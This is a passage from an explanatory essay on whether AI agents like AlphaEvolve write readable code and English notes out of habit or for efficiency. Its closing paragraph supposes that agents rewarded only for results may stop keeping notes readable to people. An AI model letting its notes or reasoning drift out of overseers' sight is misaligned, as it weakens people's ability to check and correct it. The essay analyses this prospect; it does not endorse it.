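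Different networks learn different vectors, so companies using Drexler's scheme would need a common standard or a translator for every new model, whereas today's models can all read English and Python already. Google's reasons for choosing a readable scheduling formula also count against a shared store that engineers can't read. The scheme looks more attractive for knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as what a training run looks like shortly before it fails.

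### Habit or efficiency

AI agents may write code and English notes simply because they learned from people who did. AlphaEvolve's work shows signs of this. In the classifier example, the language model recommends AdamW as generally better than Adam, which is standard advice. When AlphaEvolve rewrote the search for matrix multiplication methods, it also switched from Adam to AdamW, and it added random noise and a cyclical schedule, both familiar techniques. Companies reinforce the habit because their reviewers expect ordinary code and their tools are built for it.

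Code may also simply be a good way to do this work. It runs exactly as written, on cheap hardware, and a computer can test it at once. Novikov and colleagues credit this testing for much of AlphaEvolve's ability to keep working for a long time, since the evaluation function throws out the language model's false ideas before they can build up. They contrast it with AI Co-Scientist, another Google system, which states and judges hypotheses in ordinary language. AlphaEvolve also did well with the compiler's intermediate code, so it isn't limited to the kinds of code people like to write. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) notes that engineers don't normally edit this intermediate code. But people gave AlphaEvolve that task, and they would have rejected an answer in any other form.

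Both explanations predict what the laboratories now report, but they imply different outcomes as developers train agents more on results and less on human examples. If agents write readable code out of habit, they should do so less wherever something else scores better. If they write code because it is efficient, they should keep writing it, perhaps in a style that people find hard to follow. The efficiency explanation is weaker for English notes, because computers can't run them. Their main advantage is that people and other models can read them, and an agent rewarded only for results might have little reason to keep them readable.
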